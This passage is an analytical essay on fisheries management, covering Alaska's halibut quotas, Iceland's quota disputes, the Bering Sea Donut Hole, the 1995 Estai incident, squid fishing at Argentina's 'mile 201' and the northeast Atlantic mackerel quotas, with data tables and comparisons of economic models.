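The United States claimed its 200-mile fishing zone in a 1976 law now called the Magnuson-Stevens Act. The law created eight regional councils to manage the fish, and people from the fishing industry hold most of their appointed seats. *The Recovery in U.S. Fisheries* (Wyman 2016) describes how effectively the law removed foreigners, whose share of the zone's commercial catch fell from about 60% in 1981 to about 1% in 1991. But many members of Congress saw little need to regulate Americans, and the result was what Wyman, a law professor, calls a "tragedy of the national commons". In 1992 the government found that, of the federally managed stocks whose condition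 it knew, 43% were overfished.

Halibut had better protection than most fish. They live off both Canada and Alaska, and a joint commission that grew out of a 1923 treaty sets catch limits. Kotlarov (2018) writes in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* that the stock declined in the 1960s and early 1970s but recovered quickly once the United States closed its zone to foreign fleets.

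American boats then crowded into the halibut fishery. Longline gear was cheap, and almost any boat could carry it. Managers also timed the halibut openings to avoid other fishing seasons, so owners gave up little other fishing by joining. Hartley and Fina count 3,472 owners in the fishery in 1984 and 4,206 in 1990 in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*. Some joined because they expected the government to restrict entry soon and wanted to have a catch record when it did.

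Managers shortened the season to stay within the catch limit. It fell from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, split into 24-hour openings. Boats still often exceeded the limit, because nobody could count the catch quickly enough to stop them. Crews tangled and lost their gear on the crowded grounds. The whole year's fish reached the processing plants at once, so most of it had to be frozen, and fishermen got low prices.

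Fishermen called these openings derbies. A skipper who stayed in port during a storm could lose most of the year's halibut catch. Jiang (2015), in *Once Prone To Danger On The High Seas, New System Protects Alaska*, quotes a fisherman who remembered that young men loved the action, but Alaska's fishing industry was for a long time the deadliest in the country.

The same thing happened with sablefish, a deep-water species that foreign boats had dominated before 1976. American boats replaced them, increasing from 371 in 1985 to 822 in 1990. In one area off southeast Alaska, the season shrank from 200 days in 1984 to ten in 1994.

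The regional council approved individual quotas for both species in 1991, and they took effect in 1995. Owners who had fished between 1988 and 1990 received shares based on their best years since the mid-1980s. The council ignored catches after 1990 so that nobody would fish harder to get a larger share. An owner who holds 1 percent of an area's shares may land 1 percent of its catch limit each year.

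Halibut boats could now fish at any time in a season of about eight months. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the share of the catch sold fresh more than doubled, prices rose, and rescues and deaths fell sharply. According to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*, boats landed 99% of the halibut limit in 2010 and earned $4.86 a pound.

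| Alaska halibut | Before quotas | After quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Two or three days by the late 1980s | 245 days in 1999 |
| Boats landing halibut | 4,206 in 1990 | 1,613 in 1999, 1,090 in 2010 |
| Product | Mostly frozen | Share sold fresh more than doubled |
| Price to fishermen | Low, because the catch arrived all at once | Higher, reaching $4.86 a pound in 2010 |
| Safety | Boats went out in any weather | Sharp falls in rescues and deaths |

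The season changed at once, clearly because of the new rule. Prices are harder to interpret because inflation and smaller halibut catches also raised them. But Kotlarov cites separate economic studies that attribute part of the increase to quotas, and some of the gain came from processors, who lost bargaining power when boats no longer had to sell all their fish in the same week. Jiang reports that Alaska had no on-the-job fishing deaths in 2015 up to late November, but that figure covers every Alaskan fishery, so halibut quotas can explain only part of it.

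The halibut fleet is still larger than it needs to be. In 1999 the average boat made only about five trips, and Hartley and Fina estimate that a full-time fleet could be as little as a fifth of the size. This is partly deliberate, because the council gave up some efficiency to keep more people fishing. It capped how much quota any owner could hold, reserved shares for small boats and required most later buyers to be aboard when their quota was fished. The extra boats also cost less than they seem to, since most of the fleet brings in money from other fish for the rest of the year.

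### Do quotas save fish?

Iceland and Alaska are two favourable examples, and both have capable governments. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003, by which time 121 of them used individual quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of the highest on record. In 2003, fisheries with individual quotas were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

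The comparison has two weaknesses. First, governments don't choose fisheries for quotas at random, and the countries that used quotas most, such as Iceland and New Zealand, also had better science and enforcement than most. Costello and colleagues adjusted for such differences statistically, but they may not have accounted for all of them. Second, a small catch doesn't always mean a small stock. Their measure counts a fishery as collapsed when its catch is very low, even if a government has nearly closed it to let the stock recover.

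Later researchers looked at the fish more directly and found weaker effects. Chu (2009), in *Thirty Years Later*, found that 12 of 20 stocks grew after individual quotas were introduced, while the other eight kept declining. Essington (2010), in *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries*, found that quotas made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year but barely changed their average levels. Both results fit Iceland's first decade with quotas.

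The evidence that quotas slow the race is stronger. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) studied 39 American fisheries that had adopted quotas or similar shares. They paired each with a comparable fishery that had not, and examined how quickly boats took the catch before and after the change. On average, seasons grew longer in the fisheries that adopted shares.

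Even this design could overstate the benefit of quotas if boats that leave a quota fishery move to one without quotas, because they would shorten the season there and widen the contrast between the two. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, report that the number of active halibut boats fell by 73% between the start of the programme and 2014, and cite evidence that many of the boats that left moved into other fisheries. This movement seems unlikely to account for the whole effect, though, and it cannot explain how the halibut season went from days to months.

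### Property or a legal duty

American fish stocks as a whole have improved since the 1990s. Wyman notes that the government classed 31% of the stocks it could judge as overfished in 1997 and 16% in 2014, although it changed its definitions in between. Wyman offers three possible explanations: property rights, changes in the law, and greater involvement of fishing communities in management.

The argument for property rights depends partly on timing. Of the 19 federal programmes that give fishermen or groups a share of the catch, 13 began after 2000, when the recovery was under way. Estimates of how much of the American catch they cover range from about half to 65%.

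Meanwhile, Congress required the councils in 1996 to write plans for rebuilding overfished stocks, normally within ten years. Amendments signed in 2007 required annual catch limits and barred councils from setting them above the level their scientists recommend. Most federal fisheries had no binding catch limit before then, but all of them had one by 2012.

American law let citizens, including environmental groups, sue when the government approved too high a catch limit. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected a quota for summer flounder because it had only an 18% chance of meeting its conservation goal. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives other countries almost no way to challenge a coastal state's limits. Canada's fisheries minister faced no comparable constraint in 1989, when he allowed almost twice the cod catch that the scientific rule supported.

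In 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has brought several of these cases, reviewed 44 stocks under rebuilding plans and found that 28 had recovered or made significant progress. In a later analysis, some of the same researchers found a statistically clear improvement in the trends of 19 of the 44 after the rules took effect. Some depleted stocks would have recovered anyway, so neither figure measures the effect of the law exactly.

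Wyman leaves the three explanations open and points out that the causation could also be reversed, since fishermen object less to catch limits when fish are plentiful. The legal duty seems to explain the condition of the stocks better than property rights do. It applied even to fisheries without individual quotas, and it fixed the part of the system that had failed in Iceland before 1995. Property rights better explain the longer seasons and lower costs, and they may also have helped the limits last. Runolfsson and Arnason write that Icelandic boat owners generally supported the stricter cod limits of the 1990s, despite political pressure to catch more.

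### Who received the fish

A fishery that used to earn no rent can become very valuable once the race stops, and the people who receive the first quotas get most of that value. In both Iceland and Alaska, the first holders received their quotas free, based on their past catches. Alaska's crew members got nothing, even if they had fished for as long as the owners. Anyone who came later had to buy or lease a share from somebody who had been given one.

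There were practical reasons to give the shares away. American law at the time did not allow the government to charge for them, and Hartley and Fina argue that a sale might have let banks and large companies outbid working fishermen. Free shares also won over people who could have blocked the reform. These are reasons to give existing fishermen something at the start, but they don't show that the gift should be permanent.

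In Iceland, ownership of the shares soon became more concentrated. The ten largest companies held about 25% of the quotas for bottom-living fish in the 1991/92 season and 38% seven years later. Runolfsson and Arnason reply that the companies had more than 10,000 shareholders by 1998, including pension funds. This is a weak answer, because at Samherji, one of the two largest quota holders, five of the almost 3,900 shareholders owned 76% of the company.

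According to McDowell Group's *Icelandic fisheries*, the main complaints about Iceland's quotas were about how they were first allocated, the harm to some rural communities and the public's share of the profits. These complaints were sharper because Icelanders had fought Britain for the fish as a nation in the wars over fishing limits, and the quota law called the stocks the nation's common property. Szymkowiak and colleagues find that in Alaska, too, younger people and some remote villages lost access to the fisheries.

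Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in December 1998 that the government could not reserve fishing licences for boats already in the fishery. Parliament then opened licences to any registered vessel. This helped newcomers little, because they still needed a quota to catch any of the main species.

Two Icelandic fishermen challenged the system further by openly fishing without a quota. After the courts convicted them, they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty on civil and political rights. In 2007 a majority of the committee agreed that the men had suffered discrimination. It accepted that Iceland had to limit fishing and could reasonably have favoured existing boats at first. But it objected that a temporary measure had become permanent, letting the first owners sell or lease quotas they no longer used instead of returning them to the state. The committee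 asked Iceland to compensate the men and review the system. Its views are not legally binding, and Iceland kept the quotas.

The government has instead tried to recover some of the rent through a fishing fee based on profits. Many Icelandic companies own both boats and processing plants, so they partly set the price they charge themselves for fish, and a low price makes the fishing look less profitable. In July 2025 parliament based the calculation on market prices instead, after the speaker used a rarely invoked rule to cut short a record-long debate. Opponents were still attacking the price calculations a year later, as The Fishing Daily's *Icelandic Fishing Fees Challenged Over Flawed Price Calculations* (2026) reports.

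A fee on rent need not increase fishing or bring back the race, so it can make the system fairer with little harm to fish stocks. But it collects nothing from owners who received free quotas and have since sold them. The current holder pays the fee instead, and may already have paid the full market price for the quota.

Iceland has also reopened a small part of the fishery. The Commonwealth's *Individual Transferable Quotas for Cod Fisheries, Iceland* describes a summer coastal fishery, created in 2009 to make entry easier for newcomers. The number of boats landing cod with gear other than trawls and longlines rose from 427 in 2008 to 1,061 in 2011. In August 2026, the government raised the coastal fleet's cod allocation from 13,350 tonnes to 14,314, about 7% of the national limit (Quentin 2026). These boats need no quota of their own. They have daily catch limits but share one allocation,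 so each still has a reason to go out before the others use it up.

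## Fishing just outside the line in the Bering Sea and on the Grand Banks

Icelandic cod live almost entirely inside Iceland's zone, so a limit on Icelandic boats covers nearly all the fishing. A coastal state has less control over a stock that straddles the boundary of its zone. If it cuts its own catch, foreign boats a few miles further out can take the fish it left.

### The Donut Hole

By the late 1970s, American and Soviet 200-mile zones covered most of the Bering Sea, between Alaska and Siberia. They left a pocket of high seas in the middle, known as the Donut Hole. Large schools of pollock, a relative of cod, fed in the deep water there.

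During the 1980s the United States gave a growing share of its pollock to American boats, until it left none for foreigners. Trawlers from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China moved into the Donut Hole, and Soviet boats fished there too. The catches below, in tonnes, come from the Central Bering Sea Pollock Convention's *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties* (2024).

| Year | Donut Hole | Near Bogoslof Island, in the American zone | Eastern shelf, in the American zone |
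|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,000 | No figure | 1,092,000 |
| 1986 | 1,040,000 | No figure | 1,142,000 |
| 1987 | 1,326,000 | 377,000 | 859,000 |
| 1989 | 1,448,000 | 36,000 | 1,230,000 |
| 1990 | 917,000 | 152,000 | 1,455,000 |
| 1991 | 293,000 | 316,000 | 1,196,000 |
| 1992 | 10,000 | 241 | 1,390,000 |
| 2023 (preliminary) | None | 117 | 1,259,000 |

The fleets took about seven million tonnes from the pocket in nine years. Each year from 1987 to 1989, they caught more pollock there than all boats caught on the eastern shelf. The catch then fell by 99% in three years.

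Boats in the American zone were fishing the same stock. Scientists think an important part of it spawns near Bogoslof Island, where boats took about 970,000 tonnes from 1987 to 1991. In 1991 they caught more there than the other fleets caught in the Donut Hole. The United States had therefore also failed to manage the stock carefully.

Pollock around the Aleutian Islands, also in the American zone, declined too, from 444,000 tonnes in a 1986 survey to 78,000 in 1994. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off Alaska, some foreign boats fished there while claiming their catch came from the central Bering Sea. The recorded catches for the Donut Hole may therefore be somewhat too high.

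Fishing may not explain the whole collapse either. Many of the pollock in the basin came from one exceptionally large generation, born in 1978, and the stock would have shrunk somewhat as those fish died.

The five fishing countries and the United States agreed to stop fishing in the Donut Hole in 1992, when there was little left to catch. A permanent treaty followed on 16 June 1994 and took effect in December 1995, according to *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources*, a page from Portugal's maritime authority, DGRM. According to NOAA Fisheries, the treaty aims to restore the pollock to a level that can produce the maximum sustainable yield.

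Under the treaty, fishing can resume once the stock in the whole basin reaches 1.67 million tonnes. Nobody can survey such a large area, so scientists measure the pollock near Bogoslof Island and assume that they make up 60% of the total. The last survey, in 2020, found about 345,000 tonnes, which implies a stock of 575,000 tonnes, about a third of the threshold. The allowable catch under the Central Bering Sea Pollock Convention was zero for 2024, as in earlier years.

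As far as anyone knows, the member countries have kept to the ban. The US Coast Guard reported no fishing boats in the area, and no country applied for the trial fishing that the treaty permits. But the countries no longer put much effort into managing the stock. The United States suspended the Bogoslof survey for lack of money, to Japan's regret. China did not take part in the annual conference that began in November 2023, which stayed open until July 2024 because the members could not agree on who should host the next one.

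The United States manages pollock on the eastern Bering Sea shelf as a separate stock, and they still support one of the world's largest fisheries. The shelf is also a much richer place for pollock than the deep basin, which may explain part of the difference between the two stocks.

### The Nose and Tail

Canada's 200-mile line cuts across the Grand Banks, the shallow fishing grounds southeast of Newfoundland, and leaves about a tenth of them outside, in two areas called the Nose and the Tail. Cod, flounder and other fish cross the line.

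The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) has set catch limits for these waters since 1979. It is a regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO), a treaty body through which states make rules for shared or high-seas stocks. Canada and the European Community were both members, but a member that objected to a limit by the deadline did not have to obey it.

Spain and Portugal, whose trawlers had fished the Grand Banks for generations, joined the European Community in 1986. The Community then began objecting to NAFO's quotas and setting much larger ones for itself. This was legal, and close to what the Gordon-Schaefer model predicts, since each NAFO member could accept the limits it liked and leave conservation to the others.

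Around 1990 Spanish boats started a fishery for Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot, in the deep water beyond the banks at the edge of Canada's zone. Some of these trawlers had moved from Namibia, partly because it expelled most foreign boats from its hake grounds after becoming independent in 1990. The turbot catch rose from under 20,000 tonnes a year to more than 60,000 in some years of the early 1990s.

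NAFO set its first limit for the stock, 27,000 tonnes, for 1995. Canada won 16,300 tonnes of it in a close vote, and the European Union, as the Community had become, got 3,400. The EU objected and gave itself 18,630 tonnes. Canada and the EU could then have caught 34,930 tonnes between them, almost 30% over the limit, without counting any catch by Russia or Japan.

Each side had a case. Spain had developed the deep-water fishery and had caught most of the fish in recent years. Canada had the nearest coast, and it had just closed its cod fishery and put thousands of people out of work. Dividing the catch by recent landings would have rewarded the boats that had fished hardest, which is a poor precedent if the aim is to stop a race for fish. But Canada's share was much larger than its recent catches from the stock, so Spain understandably thought the vote unfair.

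### The Estai

Canada had prepared for a confrontation. In May 1994 Parliament passed a law that let Canadian officers arrest certain foreign boats outside the zone. Two days earlier, the government had told the International Court of Justice that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction over such arrests, which suggests it expected to lose a case there. On 3 March 1995 the government extended the rules to Spanish and Portuguese boats.

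Six days later Canadian patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler Estai, whose crew cut away its net to escape. The Canadians fired a machine gun across the trawler's bow and arrested it about 245 miles from the coast. They took it to St. John's, Newfoundland, and recovered the net, which had a liner with a finer mesh than NAFO allowed. The fisheries minister, Brian Tobin, displayed the net on a barge in New York, near where delegates were negotiating a treaty on this kind of fishing.

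On the high seas only Spain had the right to arrest a Spanish fishing boat, unless Spain agreed otherwise. Spain sent naval vessels to protect its fleet. On 26 March a Canadian crew cut the net of another Spanish trawler, the Pescamar Uno, much as Iceland's Coast Guard had done to British trawlers. Britain, which had sent frigates against Iceland, now sympathised with the Canadians and blocked EU sanctions against Canada.

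Canada and the EU settled on 20 April. Canada dropped the charges, returned the Estai's bond and removed Spanish and Portuguese boats from its list of boats to arrest. The EU accepted an independent observer on every boat and satellite tracking on about a third of them. Canada's turbot quota for 1995 fell to 10,000 tonnes, and EU boats could take about 5,000 tonnes that year on top of what they had already caught.

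Canada therefore got better policing, and the EU got more fish than NAFO had given it. The stock benefited too, because the total catch fell to between 15,000 and 20,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1998. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice. In 1998 the judges decided by 12 votes to five that Canada's reservation left them without jurisdiction, so they never ruled on whether the arrest was legal.

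Barrett treats Canada's adherence to the 200-mile limit on the Grand Banks as strong evidence that customary law restrains governments. In 2002 a Canadian parliamentary committee advised against extending the zone over the continental shelf because, it said, few other countries would benefit directly. Without their support, a wider Canadian claim could not become customary law.

But the same committee also urged Canada to take over management of these waters as a custodian, with foreign boats still fishing there, and the government refused. And in 1995 Canada had used force beyond the line without claiming the water, so custom seems to have limited Canada's claims more than its actions.

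### What the Fish Stocks Agreement added

The delegates who saw Tobin's net adopted the UN Fish Stocks Agreement in August 1995, and it came into force in December 2001. It covers straddling and highly migratory stocks, and its definition of fish includes squid. The 1982 Convention had required countries to cooperate over such stocks but did not specify what would happen if they failed to. The new agreement added some of the missing rules.

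| Weakness in the older law | What the agreement added | What still depends on consent |
|---|---|---|
| A country could fish a stock without joining the RFMO that managed it | Only RFMO members and countries that agree to apply its rules may fish the stock | Countries outside the agreement have not accepted this condition |
| Limits outside the line could be looser than those inside | The two sets of limits must be compatible, and those outside must not undermine the coastal state's | Countries still have to agree on how to divide the catch |
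| Only the flag state, where a boat is registered, could police it on the high seas | Inspectors from other RFMO members may board boats from any country in the agreement | The flag state can insist on handling the case itself |
| Members could argue about quotas indefinitely | Either side can take a dispute to binding settlement | RFMOs keep their own voting and objection rules |

Both coastal states and the countries that fish outside their zones can invoke the compatibility rule. A coastal state that closes a fishery inside its zone can argue that a large catch outside would undermine the closure. Other countries can object if a coastal state demands restraint from them while its own boats fish heavily. The agreement also requires a precautionary approach, meaning that countries must be more cautious when they know less about a stock. However, it keeps the Convention's rule that exempts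 a coastal state's decisions about fish in its own zone from binding dispute settlement.

Under these rules, Canadian inspectors could have boarded the Estai legally. If they had found the fine-mesh liner, they could have told Spain, which would have had three working days to reply. Spain could then have investigated the boat itself or authorised Canada to do so. The inspectors could have taken the Estai to port without Spain's permission only if Spain had failed to respond or to act.

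The quota would have been harder to deal with, because the EU had objected to its 3,400 tonnes and Spanish boats were therefore not bound by that limit. Canada could have started a legal case about whether the EU was cooperating in good faith, but the fishing season would probably have ended before the judges ruled. NAFO later tightened its objection procedure. Since 2017, a member that objects has had to explain why and say what it will do instead, and other members can ask a panel to review the objection.

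### Squid at mile 201

The agreement does much less off Argentina, where no RFMO manages the squid. The Argentine shortfin squid, *Illex argentinus*, spends much of its life on the continental shelf and migrates through Argentina's zone, the high seas and the zone around the Falkland Islands. Fishing boats called jiggers gather just past the Argentine line, at what fishermen call mile 201. They attract the squid at night with powerful lamps and catch them on lines of hooks.

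MercoPress (2026), a news agency in Montevideo, reported in June 2026 that 400 to 600 foreign vessels, mainly from China, South Korea and Taiwan, fished beside the Argentine zone each year. In July MercoPress (2026) gave a range of 300 to 500. The June article drew on a report by an organisation that considers this fishing one of the main threats to the region's marine life. The report estimated that Chinese fishing effort rose by 85% between 2019 and 2024.

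Nobody knows the catch precisely. The June report puts the South-West Atlantic catch of all species at 1.5 to 3 million tonnes a year. It compares this with Argentine landings of 750,000 to 900,000 tonnes and concludes that foreign fleets may take two to four times as much as Argentina. This comparison seems to count the whole regional catch as foreign. If the total includes Argentina's landings, the foreign catch could be as low as 600,000 tonnes. An RFMO would normally collect figures from each fleet and narrow the range.

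Restraint is even less rewarding with squid than with cod, because *Illex* lives for only a year or two. A squid that Argentina leaves in the water soon dies even if no one else catches it, so Argentina benefits only from its offspring. Those offspring will cross the line too, and a fleet at mile 201 can take both this year's squid and part of any gain Argentina has made for next year.

Yet a single bad season is weak evidence of overfishing. The squid season around the Falklands ended early in June 2026 for many boats, with catches well below the ten-year average. According to MercoPress (2026), the islands' fisheries department and its fishing companies saw no immediate cause for concern, and boats in the Argentine zone had a fairly good season. The numbers of short-lived squid vary greatly from year to year, and currents change where they go.

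The dispute between Argentina and Britain over the Falklands stands in the way of an obvious remedy, a regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO). Any RFMO would have to decide which of them was the coastal state there, and neither wants to weaken its claim in order to manage squid. China and Argentina both signed the Fish Stocks Agreement in the 1990s, but neither had ratified it by 2025. Even if both did, its boarding rules would not help Argentina here, because they apply only in areas that an RFMO covers. Since 2020, China has closed part of these waters to its own squid boats for three months a year, but mostly outside the main *Illex* season.

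Some of the companies also fish on the Argentine side of the line, because the zone excludes foreign-flagged boats but not foreign-owned ones. MercoPress' *Report says Chinese firms control nearly two-thirds of the squid fleet* (2026) describes research by Milko Schvartzman, who studies illegal fishing. He found that companies of Chinese origin own 53 of the 84 Argentine-flagged jiggers. Those boats must follow Argentine rules, so their owners' nationality does not necessarily affect the stock.

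Schvartzman thinks the ownership has weakened enforcement. In SeafoodSource's *Chinese companies control nearly two-thirds of Argentina’s own squid fleet*, he says he detected several foreign jiggers entering the zone in one season, and that nearby Argentine boats no longer reported such incursions as they once had. He attributes this to the same companies owning boats on both sides of the line. That is plausible, but he is one researcher inferring a motive from the absence of reports, and a crew might fail to report an intruder for other reasons.

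### Closing the rest of the sea

Because the boundary creates these problems, the economist Rögnvaldur Hannesson has suggested extending national zones until no high seas are left. Others would keep the zones and close the high seas to all fishing.

In *Close the High Seas to Fishing?* (2014), White and Costello made the economic case for a ban on high-seas fishing. They modelled migratory fish such as tuna, with 42% of the ocean in national zones and 58% in the high seas. In their first example, a stock is spread in those proportions across ten countries' zones and the high seas. When the high seas are open, competition drives the stock down to a third of its most profitable size.

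A ban quadruples the stock on the high seas and increases it by 30% inside the zones. The total catch rises by 42% and profit more than doubles, although boats fish in less than half of the ocean. The ten countries still compete with one another, so profit reaches only 68% of what it would be with full cooperation.

White and Costello find that a ban on high-seas fishing is beneficial in nearly all cases if at least 20% of the fishery lies inside national zones. If almost all of it lies outside, the ban mainly sacrifices the catch. The problem when almost all of it lies inside is fishing by neighbouring countries, which closing the high seas does little to reduce. Extending the zones reduces unrestricted fishing on the high seas, but the gain is limited by the same problem because the fish then cross from one country's waters into another's.

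Barrett ranks free seas above full enclosure for migratory fish, and a ban below both. His model and White and Costello's put these policies in the same order by stock size, with a ban leaving the most fish, but the models differ on the cost of catching them.

If a country in Barrett's model may fish only a share *v* of the ocean, its boats travel less but also catch less. To get the same catching power as one boat that roams everywhere, it needs 1/*v* boats. The cost of that catching power is

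*c*/*v* + *gL*,

where *c* is again the port cost, *g* the cost of each mile and *L* the length of the whole ocean. The travel cost is the same under every rule, because more boats each make shorter trips. Only the cost of keeping boats in port changes, and it rises as each country's share of the sea shrinks.

Suppose ten countries fish a stock that ranges over the whole ocean. The port cost is 2, the full voyage costs 10, and one boat that fishes everywhere would earn 100 if the stock were untouched. The earlier formulas for ten deciders then give the results below.

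| Rule | Share of the ocean each country may fish | Cost of equal catching power | Stock left, % of unfished | Total catch, free seas = 100 | Total profit, free seas = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free seas everywhere | 100% | 12 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Zones over 42% of the ocean, high seas open | 62% | 13 | 21 | 104 | 97 |
| Full enclosure | 10% | 30 | 36 | 145 | 63 |
| Zones over 42%, high seas closed | 4% | 58 | 61 | 148 | 23 |

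The ban triples the stock and raises the catch by almost half, but it cuts profit by three-quarters. The ten countries keep more than eleven times as many boats as they would under free seas, and each boat works a tiny strip of water.

That loss depends on assuming that a boat can fish each stretch of water only once, which Banzhaf rejects. If boats can return, a country confined to a tenth of the sea can send the same number of boats over that area ten times. Banzhaf doesn't extend the comparison to a ban, but because the fish spread out instantly, dropping the assumption would make all four rows of the table identical.

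Banzhaf's other change is crowding. Suppose the catch at one spot rises with the square root of the fishing effort. A sole owner adds boats until the last one's extra catch just covers its cost. If ten countries fish the spot, each considers only the tenth of the crowding that falls on its own boats. For a given stock, they together put in 3.6 times as much effort as the owner but land only 1.9 times as much fish. Enclosure ends this crowding, so full enclosure yields more profit than free seas or any mixture of the two.

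That reversal does not quite test Barrett's argument directly, because Banzhaf drops the separate port cost when he adds crowding. Leaving it out seems fair, though, because the port cost no longer favours free seas once boats can cover their own waters repeatedly. This version of the model does not settle whether a ban would help. A ban would waste effort by crowding the boats into less water, but it would also let the stock grow, which no country in the model takes into account.

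White and Costello's large gains come from a different assumption about how fast the fish mix. As Banzhaf describes their model, boats fish down the stock at each place during a season, and the fish spread out again only when the next season starts, so a fish in the closed area is safe for the season. In Barrett's model the closed area protects nothing directly, because any fish in it can be in a national zone a moment later. White and Costello also assume that boats catch fish more cheaply where there are more of them, and they leave out the cost of distance. A bigger stock therefore lowers costs in the zones, and the model includes no costs from longer voyages or idle boats to offset those savings.

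In practice, tuna do not mix instantly and boats fish the same water more than once, so White and Costello's ranking looks more credible than Barrett's for many migratory stocks. The size of the gain is doubtful, however, and all of these models leave out the cost of patrolling the high seas. White and Costello find that a ban can be worthwhile even if some boats ignore it, but someone would still have to find and stop enough of the violators. Countries with large high-seas fleets, such as China, Japan and Spain, could lose from a ban, while countries whose boats fish only in their own waters would catch more fish without giving up anything.

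None of this is a reason to leave the Nose and Tail or mile 201 open. Barrett's case for free seas applies to countries that would lose access to one another's waters. In his model, a single coastal state facing distant-water fleets gains by excluding them. Widening the limit is legally and politically difficult because most governments would gain little from it.

Governments did agree on an exception for salmon. Salmon hatch in rivers, go to sea and return to spawn, so the country that owns the river has an obvious claim to them. The 1982 Convention generally confines salmon fishing to waters inside the 200-mile line, and Barrett notes that custom now supports what amounts to a ban on the high seas. This excludes other countries, but the salmon countries still compete with one another because the fish pass through several zones.

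### The high-seas biodiversity treaty

In June 2023 governments adopted a treaty, often called the High Seas Treaty, on marine life in the waters and seabed beyond national control. It came into force on 17 January 2026. It does not ban high-seas fishing, and its members cannot use it to set fishing quotas or manage fish inside national zones.

The treaty's members can create protected areas on the high seas. They try to decide by consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of those voting can approve an area. A member that objects in time, on one of the grounds the treaty allows, does not have to apply the decision, but should still take other measures with an equivalent effect where it can. Countries that have not joined the treaty have no duty to respect the area.

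Fishing limits inside a protected area are still mostly up to the RFMOs. The treaty requires its members to respect the powers of existing bodies and not to undermine them. If an RFMO already has authority over the fishing, the members can recommend a closure to it and press their own governments to vote for one. This could have some effect because many governments belong to both the treaty and the RFMO, but one fishing country can still block action in an RFMO that decides by consensus.

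The treaty also requires governments to assess the likely environmental effects of some new activities on the high seas, although assessments under other bodies' rules can often replace these. Its rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic material, such as compounds for medicines, do not apply to ordinary fishing.

The legal position is less clear in waters without an RFMO. No organisation has authority over the squid off Argentina, so supporters could argue that the treaty allows its members to restrict jigging in a protected area there, because doing so would not obviously intrude on anyone's powers. The fishing countries would probably dispute this, and any that joined the treaty could use its objection procedure. The treaty's members had until January 2027 to hold their first meeting, so the squid boats at mile 201 fished the whole 2026 season without any new restriction under the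 treaty.

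## Northeast Atlantic mackerel and the contest between neighbouring zones

Closing the high seas would do little for northeast Atlantic mackerel, because boats catch most of it inside national zones. In 2024 only 14% of the catch came from international waters. The stock migrates through the zones of six coastal states: Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union, which negotiates on fisheries as one. Russian boats fish the stock on the high seas, though Russia is not one of the coastal states.

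Most of these governments have good scientists and well-policed fleets. From 2019 to 2024 the total catch never exceeded the sum of their declared quotas, but those quotas added up to far more than the stock could support. In the Gordon-Schaefer example, seven parties deciding independently would leave a stock at 30% of its unfished size and together earn 44% of a sole owner's rent.

### A new fish in Icelandic waters

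Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005, about 37,000 tonnes in 2007 and 112,000 in 2008. The figures come from *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the yearly advice of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments around the North Atlantic.

Mackerel had begun to feed further north and west in summer. The Thünen-Institut's *Erläuterung des ICES Advice für 2026*, a commentary from a German research institute, attributes the change to a growing stock and a changing climate. The share of the catch taken in the Norwegian Sea and the waters around Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland rose from less than 10% in 2006 to 49% in 2014, when the stock peaked.

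| Catch, tonnes | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 4,000 | 112,000 | 121,000 | 173,000 | 90,000 |
| Faroe Islands | 12,000 | 11,000 | 71,000 | 150,000 | 72,000 |
| Greenland | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | 79,000 | 15,000 |
| Norway | 122,000 | 122,000 | 234,000 | 278,000 | 250,000 |
| Britain | 103,000 | 125,000 | 160,000 | 288,000 | 226,000 |
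| Russia | 34,000 | 33,000 | 59,000 | 116,000 | 85,000 |
| All countries | 489,000 | 635,000 | 877,000 | 1,402,000 | 898,000 |

Iceland had the same legal right to mackerel in its zone as to cod. The countries that already fished the stock saw Iceland as a newcomer taking fish they had shared among themselves for years. Neither the 1982 Convention nor the Fish Stocks Agreement settled how the catch should be divided.

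The older fishing countries had not been especially careful either. In 2005, before Iceland caught much mackerel, the total catch was 31% above the top of the range scientists advised.

### Advice and quotas

Since 2010 the governments have had no common limit, so each declares its own quota. The table compares the sum of these quotas with the scientific advice. For 2010 and 2014, when scientists gave a range, the excess is measured from the top of that range.

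| Year | Advised catch, tonnes | Sum of declared quotas, tonnes | Quotas above advice | Catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 55% | 877,000 |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 38% | 1,402,000 |
| 2018 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 81% | 1,024,000 |
| 2019 | 770,000 | 864,000 | 12% | 838,000 |
| 2021 | 852,000 | 1,199,000 | 41% | 1,083,000 |
| 2023 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 52% | 1,057,000 |
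| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 34% | 898,000 |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 32% | 755,000 (expected) |

The quotas include some fish that countries carried over from the year before, so the percentages would be slightly lower for new quota alone. ICES calculates that actual catches have exceeded its advice by 39% on average since 2010.

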